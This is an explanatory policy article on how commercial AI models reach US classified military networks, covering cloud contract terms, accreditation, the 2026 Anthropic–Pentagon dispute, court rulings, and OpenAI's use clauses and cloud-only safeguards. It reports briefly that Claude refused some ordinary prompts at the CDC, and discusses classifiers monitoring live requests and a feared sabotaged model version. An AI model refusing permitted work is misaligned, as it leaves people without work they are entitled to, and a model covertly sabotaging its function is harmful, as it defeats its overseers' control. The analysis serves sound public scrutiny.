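# Defining safe deployment of AI in military and intelligence settings: what cloud contract terms leave out

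## How AI reaches classified networks and what cloud contracts promise

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now run commercial AI models on classified networks, the closed computer systems that hold government secrets. The best known are large language models, which are trained on vast collections of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and, once connected to other software, carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By May 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War in its own documents) had reached agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", a phrase from its press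 release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

When companies and officials explain why such a deployment is safe, they point to the uses the contract permits, where the model runs, the network's security accreditation and the developer's safeguards. All of these matter, but whether together they make the system safe depends on who controls what. The simplest way to see that is to follow one question through the system.

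### One request, there and back

The best-documented route is the one by which Claude reached the Pentagon. Anthropic, the developer, trained the model. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, was the integrator and built the model into software that it supplies to the government. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing in its data centres, was the cloud provider. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the three had been supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Claude ran on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit.

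Suppose an analyst asks Maven to summarise forty reports on traffic at a port. The Pentagon decides who may log in and which reports each user may open. The integrator's software takes the question, fetches the reports, adds its own instructions and combines them into a prompt, the text the model receives. If the software fails to fetch a report, the summary will omit it, however good the model is. The prompt then goes to the cloud provider's servers, where a copy of the model computes an answer. The integrator's software receives the answer and may show it as prose or turn it into entries in a table or on a map. The analyst then decides what to do with it.

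The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role ended when it supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, and the government did not dispute this. Anthropic could not read the prompts or access, alter or shut down a deployed copy, so the company that knew most about how Claude goes wrong could not see when it did so in the field. The deployed copy also did not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before approving.

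The contracts follow a different path from the requests. Anthropic had its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, but the working deployment ran through partners. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what users may not do with the model, bound the platform partners who had agreed to it. The court called that policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If the port summary leaves out the one report that mattered, the Pentagon can complain to the integrator and the integrator can complain to the developer, but each can plausibly argue that the fault lay in someone else's part of the chain.

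This route is now closing. The Pentagon began replacing Claude after the 2026 dispute over use limits, and Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the move was nearly complete for classified work. The dispute has since produced conflicting court rulings and a request for rehearing that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as pending in November.

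OpenAI, which signed for classified use on 27 February 2026, describes a different division of labour. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says that it runs and updates the safety stack (the developer's technical safeguards) itself, and that its own security-cleared engineers help the government. It also says that the deployment is cloud-only, meaning that the model runs in data centres and never on the device, such as a drone, that acts on its output. The alternative is edge deployment, in which the model runs on or near that device. This suits equipment that may lose its connection, but it usually gives the developer less access to the running model. The details of the contract given here come from OpenAI, and the government has released the text only with heavy redactions.

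Claude also ran on a cloud provider's servers, but its developer could neither see into those servers nor switch the model off. A buyer needs to know both where a model runs and who controls it, because the word "cloud" doesn't specify who has control.

### The terms on which vendors sell cloud AI

The way the government buys an AI model determines how much of an ordinary cloud contract still applies. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, sets out the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. When an agency buys AI as a commercial product, the vendor's standard terms are the starting point, and the vendor need not grant the government wider rights than it grants anyone else. When the AI is an added feature of office software that the agency already licenses, the existing licence governs it. An agency that orders from the government's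 central purchasing schedule gets the terms that the schedule's managers negotiated. Under the standard rules, full negotiation gives an agency the most room to set its own terms, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI. For its 2025 prototypes, the Pentagon used other transaction agreements, which are contracts made outside the standard federal procurement rules, on whatever terms the two sides agree.

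Cloud vendors' standard terms differ in detail but cover similar topics. The vendor promises a level of uptime, the share of each month for which the service will respond to requests, and typically credits the customer's bill if it falls short. The vendor is responsible for securing the buildings, hardware and underlying software, while the customer is responsible for its own accounts, settings and data. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. A warranty disclaimer excludes most of the assurances a buyer might otherwise assume, including that the output is accurate. Vendors of AI services often add a limit on high-risk use, under which customers must not rely on the output alone where a mistake could injure someone, or are responsible for checking it. Anthropic's usage policy had a similar limit, which ruled out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

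These terms are not underhanded. A vendor that sells the same service to a small business and an air force cannot know how much harm a wrong answer will do, so it leaves that risk with the customer, who can. The customer then has to manage the risk, and the uptime figure does not help with that.

A service that promises 99.9% uptime may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If analysts send it 10,000 questions that month, and it never goes down but answers 2% of them wrongly, the vendor has met its promise even though the analysts received 200 wrong answers. The vendor would still have met it if all 10,000 answers had been wrong. A two-hour outage would breach the promise, but an outage does less harm in one respect, because everybody notices it, whereas a wrong summary of the port reports looks like a right one.

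The 2% can also compound over a series of steps. Much of the Pentagon's interest is in agents, models that carry out many steps with little supervision. If each step has a 2% chance of error, the errors are independent and nothing catches them, about one in three twenty-step tasks will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%). Real errors are seldom independent (a model that misreads one place name will probably misread it again), so the true figure could be higher or lower, and only measurement on the actual task would show which.

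A buyer could ask the vendor to promise a level of accuracy in the model's answers. The contract would need test questions drawn from the buyer's own work, an agreed definition of a wrong answer, someone other than the vendor to grade the answers, and a consequence for missing the target. Tillipman argues more broadly that the Pentagon's preference for speed and commercial terms works against such clauses. Its buying methods make it hard for companies to restrict the government, and also for the government to obtain transparency requirements or audit rights.

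### Impact Levels and the authority to operate

Before AI software can hold secret data, an official has to approve the system it runs on. The Pentagon grades cloud services by how sensitive the data in them may be. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* explains that these grades, called Impact Levels, are security classifications under the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's information-technology agency. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for Levels 4 and 5, the highest for unclassified information and for "controlled unclassified" information, which is not secret but still needs protection. Level 6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", so its meaning in a contract is less settled than it may appear.

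An authority to operate is an official's formal acceptance of an information system's security risk. Like an Impact Level, it depends on who can get in, how the system stores and separates data, and what happens after a breach. Neither covers the accuracy of a model's answers, so a model that puts the port on the wrong coast can still pass if the system has the right encryption.

Accreditation still has some bearing on the quality of answers, because good security makes it harder for an intruder to change the summary by tampering with the forty reports or the model. But it does not prevent the model's own errors, which are well known. Large language models can give answers that "reflect skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put it. Evidence about such errors has to come from an exercise separate from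 accreditation. For Claude, evaluators gave each new model prompts that imitated real applications and compared its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses.

That is the right kind of test, but outsiders don't know the scores, the pass mark, or the range of missions that the prompts imitated. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Secretary of Defense what internal testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use, and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. In the same letter, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful detail on testing or safeguards.

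Public accounts of approval tend to focus on security and speed. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon cleared an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that industry participants say approval for classified networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or more. A shorter process may mean less paperwork or fewer checks, and readers can't tell which from the duration alone.

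### The four prototype agreements of July 2025

Much of the AI now running on classified networks grew out of four research deals. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's had come first, in June, when an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that deals with other companies would follow within weeks. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the sums committed can be far smaller. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement, which now runs to June 2027, with a potential value of $1,999,999.

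OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. OpenAI listed health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defence, and said that every use must fit its usage policies. The Pentagon, in its notice of the same award, cited national security challenges in "warfighting" as well as in administration, and the prototype is broad enough to cover both.

More detail came from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The companies could receive briefings on missions and threats, as well as benchmark datasets (sets of test questions for military uses). In return, they would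 brief officials on how their models perform, forecast the risks of their upcoming models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises.

Two of these provisions concern evidence of safety. Benchmark datasets help a developer find where its model fails at military work. But if the developer then trains on the same questions, a later high score on them means little, so a careful buyer would hold some questions back. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the risk forecasts. She sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report the dangers of their own products and would rely on independent assessment. Her objection is strong if the forecast decides whether a system goes into use, but weaker if the forecast is one input among several, because a developer knows things about its model that an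 outside assessor would take months to find.

Later amendments added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions of those items. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government released none of its text. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their agreements for classified networks had not yet been made public and could include one.

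Even when contract text is released, it can be unclear whether it is the final version. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would seldom decline a request. OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer then confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said some days later that it was not the final text. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for signed contracts, and no page bore the word "draft". The matching passage in the February amendment is blacked out, so nobody outside the two parties can check whether it contains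 the disputed wording.

The public knows even less about the eight agreements of May 2026. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling details on the day of the announcement. The press release calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but the list includes both developers such as OpenAI and firms such as Oracle and Amazon Web Services, whose main role here is to host other companies' models. Warren asked for the full text of each agreement and whether the terms were the same for all eight. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell which company, if any, is responsible when a model gives a wrong answer.

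### A working definition of safe deployment

A testable definition of safe deployment would be tied to a particular job. Under such a definition, deployment is safe when an AI system is used for a stated purpose under stated conditions, there is evidence that the risk of stated harms is acceptable, and a named person accepts that risk.

The purpose has to be specific enough that an examiner can tell whether the system fails at it. "Summarise shipping reports for an analyst who will read the originals" meets this test, because an examiner can compare fifty summaries with the original reports and count what is missing. "Enhance military decision making" is too vague, and so is "lawful operational use", which limits how the system may be used but doesn't specify what it is for.

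Conditions cover everything around the model that could change the result, including the exact version, the integrator's software, the data, the users and the time they have. The version alone can matter. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude instead of the model made for government, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Both versions were called Claude, but evidence about one would have misled a user of the other.

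Somebody then has to list the possible harms, because a system that avoids one may still cause another. For the port summary, these might include a missed report, an invented ship, a leak of the source material, or a refusal to answer when the analyst has only ten minutes. If the summary is used to compile a list of targets, there are more possible harms and the tolerable error rate is lower, even though the model, network and contract are the same.

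Evidence means measurements of how the system performs for that purpose under those conditions. In its press release, the Pentagon cites the 1.3 million people who have used its unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, and their tens of millions of prompts, which show demand. Evidence also requires a baseline, because whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on whether tired analysts working alone miss 5% or 1%. The comparison with human responses in the Claude evaluations was a first step towards such a baseline.

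The accountable person is the element closest to existing practice, since an authority to operate already requires a named official to accept the risk to the information system. The definition instead requires someone who accepts the risk of wrong answers in the mission, has seen the evidence, and has the power to stop the use.

The requirements for a general-purpose assistant can vary by class of use, according to the stakes, because nobody will write a file for every question that more than a million users type into it. A line of policy is enough for drafting leave requests, but ranking buildings for a strike needs its own tests and signed approval, even if the assistant is already approved for office work.

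## What use clauses forbid and who can enforce them

A use clause sets out what the buyer may and may not do with a model. Use clauses have caused more public argument than any other term in the Pentagon's AI contracts, because Anthropic has been losing its place on classified networks for refusing to drop two use limits. The wording and the enforcement of a clause need separate checks, because a clause that sounds strict can forbid very little, and one that forbids a great deal can still leave nobody able to stop a breach.

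### Two exceptions and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its policy for defence customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic kept two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

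In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all contracts for AI services, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Such a clause permits everything the law permits and removes any further limits set by the vendor. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that Hegseth also instructed officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads this as covering technical limits as well as contractual ones, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request also constrains its user.

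On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of sensitive government systems. Or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were at odds, since the second treated as indispensable a product that the first treated as a danger. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

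### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued under two different statutes in two different courts, and the results point in opposite directions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also held that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth had used, which concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read that law as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She rejected the company's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favour of several agencies that had taken no final action against it.

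Lin did not decide whether the two exceptions were wise, or whether using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare would be lawful. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The judgment protects vendors that argue publicly about a use clause, but it does not give them a right to have the clause accepted.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that observers expected the government to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled on the other designation.

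The Pentagon won that ruling on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second designation rested on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that no bad motive is needed. Anthropic cannot turn off a deployed copy, but the majority considered it enough that the company shapes each new version through training. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand, and the second is enough to keep Claude out.

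The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority is right, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's open insistence on a limit as grounds for excluding it from the supply chain, which affects every use clause a vendor might propose from now on. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objects to the uncertainty the ruling adds, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes.

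Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they are reason enough not to treat the September ruling as settled law.

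### OpenAI's clauses, phrase by phrase

OpenAI announced that the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes". It also announced three red lines: the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. Both announcements can be accurate only if the law already forbids what the red lines forbid or the contract adds its own limits. The clauses OpenAI published rely heavily on existing law, but they are excerpts, and a definition elsewhere in the contract could change what any of them means.

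The weapons clause bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons". OpenAI's own red line does not include the word "independently". Suppose a model ranks forty vehicles near a port as targets, an officer approves the list in ninety seconds, and drones attack the vehicles on it. The model did most of the choosing, but an official could argue that it did not direct the drones independently because an officer approved the list. An official could argue the same about a model whose answers go to a second program, which then issues the commands. The published text defines neither "independently" nor "direct", so the Pentagon's operators and lawyers would initially decide what those words cover.

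The same sentence limits the ban to "any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban has no effect where no such requirement exists. The Pentagon writes Department policy, so it can narrow the ban by changing its own rules. The ban would also not cover a weapon if the policy required only something looser than control, such as a commander's judgement about when and where to switch the weapon on.

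The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same structure, because it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval "under the same authorities". For example, a model could score people for extra checks at the gates of a base. The clause allows this if no rule requires a person to approve each score, although the scoring looks much like the automated decision-making that OpenAI's third red line describes.

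The agreement as first announced ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording arguably didn't cover monitoring limited to a date range and a list of keywords. OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March after a public backlash that, according to Tillipman, included a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees.

The new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", lists several of them, and then bars intentional domestic surveillance. Tillipman thinks the opening words may either reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that the law already forbids. She thinks the agreement's structure favours the government, because it defines the limits by laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets. Suppose analysts at a military command collect the messages of a foreign ship's officers, including their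 exchanges with a shipping broker in Houston. If government lawyers consider the collection lawful, the contract gives the broker no further protection under the second reading.

The word "intentionally" leaves a different gap, because it may exclude surveillance that is a by-product of another task. For example, an analyst might ask for a summary of suspicious activity at an American port and receive a table of dockworkers with their shifts, contacts and movements. The analyst did not set out to monitor the dockworkers but now has the table and may keep it. The published text does not define "domestic surveillance", so Tillipman warns that compliance may come to depend on how officials describe a task, regardless of what it produces. She concludes that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or sets a procedure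 for handling them.

OpenAI did gain something from the next sentence, which records that the Pentagon "understands" the ban to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. A later official would therefore struggle to argue that buying the data takes a project outside the contract. But the word "deliberate", like "intentionally" before it, leaves unintended tracking outside the ban.

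The clearest limit is on who may use the system. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. An auditor could check this against a list of accounts, without guessing at anyone's intentions. But the contract language OpenAI quotes does not include this affirmation, so it is unclear whether violating it would breach the contract.

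### Does the contract fix today's rules?

OpenAI says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that use of its models must stay within those standards even if the government later loosens its rules. If that is correct, the agreement does much more than restate the law, because it turns a policy that the Secretary can normally change alone into a promise that the Pentagon would need OpenAI's consent to depart from.

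The best evidence for the claim is that the contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, with a date: "dtd 25 January 2023". In Washington Technology, Tillipman calls this limited support. The date suggests a particular version, but its effect depends on whether the contract adopts the directive as it stood on a given day or as the Pentagon amends it. OpenAI has not published the language that would settle this.

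The date's position weakens the claim further. It appears in the sentence on testing, which requires verification and realistic trials before AI goes into autonomous systems, while the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date. A court could therefore hold the Pentagon to the 2023 testing rules and still let the human control requirement follow whatever policy is in force.

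The surveillance clauses are no firmer. They cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the National Security Act of 1947, but the years are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. "Applicable" law most naturally means these statutes as they stand when somebody uses the system, rather than as Congress first passed them.

The question now matters in practice because a June 2026 memorandum orders an update of the weapons directive. Once the new version takes effect, OpenAI's reading would hold the Pentagon to the 2023 rules when it uses OpenAI's models and to the new rules when it uses other companies' models. The Pentagon has good reason to resist that result, since it rejected Anthropic's terms on the ground that a supplier should not limit lawful operations. OpenAI may have secured its reading in a passage that remains secret. Based on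 the published text, a cautious reader should assume that the rules can change, except perhaps the testing requirement. One sentence adopting the listed rules "as in effect on 27 February 2026, regardless of later amendment" would settle the matter, and publishing it seems unlikely to reveal any secret.

### What a vendor can do about a breach

Restating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI could not normally go to court to assert other people's Fourth Amendment rights, as Tillipman explains. But if the contract repeats the Fourth Amendment's limits, the company can claim that the government broke a promise made to it. The remedies it can get depend on the type of contract.

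Under the standard procurement rules, the Contract Disputes Act governs disagreements over the contract. The contractor must usually keep working while it pursues its claim, and if it wins, it usually receives money. This process suits a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but if the Pentagon used a model to track Americans, the developer might lose almost no money, and paying it would not help the people tracked. Because they are not parties to the contract, they would normally have no claim under it and would have to discover the tracking and then sue under another law.

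Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act. The parties can copy the Act's procedures or design better ones, but if they do neither, no standard dispute process applies. OpenAI has not said which kind of contract covers its classified work. The amendment it signed on 27 February 2026 modifies its 2025 prototype agreement, which suggests that the work falls under an other transaction agreement. If so, OpenAI could have negotiated a right to an urgent ruling or a temporary halt, but nothing it has published mentions one.

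Enforcement is even harder when the developer works through an integrator, because the Pentagon may not have signed the document that contains the use limits. The developer would then have to enforce them against its own business partner, which is reluctant to confront the Pentagon, its largest customer.

The remaining remedy is termination, which OpenAI says it could use if the government broke the contract's terms. The provisions that determine whether it would first have to give notice or allow the Pentagon time to correct the breach remain secret. Termination is a crude remedy because it withdraws the model from all users, including those who summarise shipping reports and have broken no rule. It also comes too late to prevent the breach that prompts it.

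A vendor may not be able to withdraw its service at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. Hegseth's public order of 27 February both expelled Anthropic and required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

All these remedies are slower than the conduct they address. A strike takes minutes, and a search of personal data may take an afternoon. Anthropic filed its challenge to a government designation in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and received a decision on 25 September, 200 days later, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case. A contract claim follows a different route, but Tillipman expects a dispute over a contested use to take months or years as well. A vendor also cannot seek a remedy until it learns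 of the breach, and Anthropic might never have learned of one because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract", in which deals between the government and individual companies settle questions about surveillance and lethal force that would otherwise go to Congress. These deals bind only the parties who sign them, and the parties can rewrite them quickly and in private. The changes of 2 March support her point. They made OpenAI's terms stricter within days of signature, but later changes could relax the terms just as quickly. She accepts that the Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says, but she objects that procurement officials and vendors now work out how those laws apply to new AI capabilities in negotiations the public cannot follow.

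She also finds an unresolved conflict inside OpenAI's agreement. The Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. The public doesn't know which term would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped that good models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He seems to be relying more on the company's bargaining power than on a contractual right.

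### The case against a supplier's veto

The government's argument deserves more attention than its social media posts encouraged. Voters elect the President and Congress, the Senate confirms the Secretary, and commanders answer to all of them under military law, whereas nobody elects an AI company's executives. If a contract bans "mass" surveillance and the vendor can enforce the ban, somebody at the vendor has to decide how many people must be watched before the surveillance counts as "mass". That person could make an error that gets people killed and still keep their job. Amodei accepted in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

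The argument is stronger when time is short. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If a swarm of drones attacks a base, officers may have only a few minutes to respond. An officer who thinks a tool might need the supplier's permission at that moment will leave it out of the plan, even if the supplier would always have agreed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, makes this point about "operational uncertainty", which causes harm even before a supplier refuses a request. There are eight suppliers on classified networks, and the problem would multiply if each kept its own private list of exceptions.

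The government's lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge*. A buyer who cannot see inside a model has to trust its maker, which is harder when the maker disagrees with the buyer's missions. The D.C. Circuit gave such concerns great weight from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

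The evidence weighs against some of these points. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so a commander who ignored them would have broken a contract, but Claude would have kept running. The government later conceded that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that a future version might arrive sabotaged. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model. OpenAI's arrangement could interrupt a mission, because OpenAI runs classifiers on live requests. Tillipman notes the irony that the Pentagon accepted this risk from OpenAI but turned away Anthropic, which could not have interrupted a mission.

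Nor are supplier restrictions unusual. Contractors limit the government's use of their products all the time, as Tillipman points out.

The more serious reply is that the government's argument works best when the law is clear, and for these two uses it isn't. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". Laws written when a person had to read each file did not need to cover a model that can read all of them. Until Congress or a court decides what is lawful, an "any lawful use" clause in practice leaves that question to lawyers for the executive branch, which is also the party that wants to use the system. Those lawyers' opinions may be secret.

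Anthropic's exception for autonomous warfare also rested partly on a different kind of claim, that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. A company can state its product's technical limits without usurping anyone's authority, as a crane maker does when it states a maximum load. Claude's error rate would stay the same even if Congress made every autonomous strike lawful.

A company is not the right body to settle the law. The government has the better argument on that question, and the gap in the law is a reason for Congress to act. But a supplier's statement about what its product can do is evidence, and a buyer that removes it from the contract needs to replace it with its own test results.

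### A wider clause for civilian agencies

The same approach may spread beyond defence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for the whole government, has proposed a clause that would require AI vendors to allow "any lawful" government purpose. The clause was still a draft in March 2026, when Tillipman reported that it would also bar AI systems from refusing outputs or analyses on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

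The draft addresses a real problem, as Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed. But a vendor may train a model to decline a question either because the vendor disapproves of the purpose or because the model tends to get the answer dangerously wrong. If "discretionary policies" covers both kinds of refusal, the agency would get confident but unreliable answers to questions the model used to decline. A better draft would let the vendor keep any refusal it can justify to the agency with test results.

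### What a testable use clause needs

A use clause is testable if someone outside the dispute can look at a particular use and say whether the contract allows it. A usable definition of domestic surveillance, for example, would describe the banned output, such as any answer that links an identifiable American to a place, a contact or an activity. Before signing, the parties can test the definition by having two lawyers separately sort the same 200 sample requests into allowed and forbidden. If the lawyers disagree about 40, the clause leaves one request in five to the judgment of whoever is on duty. The parties can then rewrite the clause until the lawyers disagree less often.

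A clause that defines surveillance by its output would cover the table of dockworkers, but it would also cover thousands of harmless answers, so it needs a rule for incidental results. The software could hide the names by default, regardless of intent, log the event, and delete the details after a fixed period unless an official gives a written reason to keep them. A monthly count of these events would also help identify mislabeled tasks. For example, a task described as port security is probably mislabeled if it produces 3,000 of them in a month.

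Somebody also has to interpret the clause in doubtful cases. A public official from outside the command requesting the ruling would be a good choice, because the government objects to a supplier's veto and the command might interpret the clause in its own interest. The contract should name the office, set a deadline in hours, and require written decisions that security-cleared staff at the developer can read. For emergencies, it could let a commander proceed under their own name and face review afterwards, so that troops under fire never have to call a company. That exception would exclude any use, such as autonomous attack, for which nobody has yet shown that the model is reliable.

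The last requirement is a remedy that takes effect before harm occurs. Ending the whole contract would take too long and cut off every user. A narrower remedy would suspend one category of use within hours while every other user carried on. The named official would order the suspension, so the decision would stay with the government. The parties can test this remedy in advance by having a tester submit a request that the clause plainly forbids while an observer records whether anybody notices and how long the suspension takes. If it takes nine days, the parties learn before anyone is hurt that the remedy does not work.

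## What cloud-only deployment does and does not prevent

OpenAI's contract leaves much to the Pentagon's interpretation, but the company also relies on running its models only in the cloud, which it argues "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, as writing that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". She has a point, since a government lawyer can reinterpret the word "independently" but can't put a model on a drone that way.

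Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains the reasoning. A weapon that attacks without human help has to decide in real time, and an enemy can cut its connection to a data centre, so the model that makes the decision has to be aboard the weapon. OpenAI supplies no models for use aboard weapons, so its models cannot be making the decision. This argument assumes that the connection is likely to fail and that a single model does all the deciding, but neither assumption holds for every strike.

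### What the restriction secures

A drone that has lost its link cannot query a model in a data centre. If the parties keep to the contract, no OpenAI model will choose targets aboard a weapon that has lost communications.

Cloud-only deployment also keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in fewer places. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to train it to stop refusing requests. Guards and access logs can protect a few data centres, but in any war some drones will come down in enemy-held territory, along with any weights stored on them.

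Finally, every request must pass through servers where software can log or block it. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers, which are models that label requests so that software can stop forbidden ones. Classifiers can check only what passes through them. According to The Verge's source on the negotiations, quoted by Transformer, a classifier could not confirm that a person had reviewed a target before the strike.

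The restriction applies only to OpenAI's models, so the Pentagon can put another company's model on the same drone. A drone that loses its link may also continue attacking a target it received from the cloud a minute earlier. Whether it does depends on the drone's own software, and a tester can find out by cutting the link halfway through an exercise.

### A strike, step by step

American officers commonly divide a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If the cloud-only argument is right, at least one of these steps should require a large model on the weapon.

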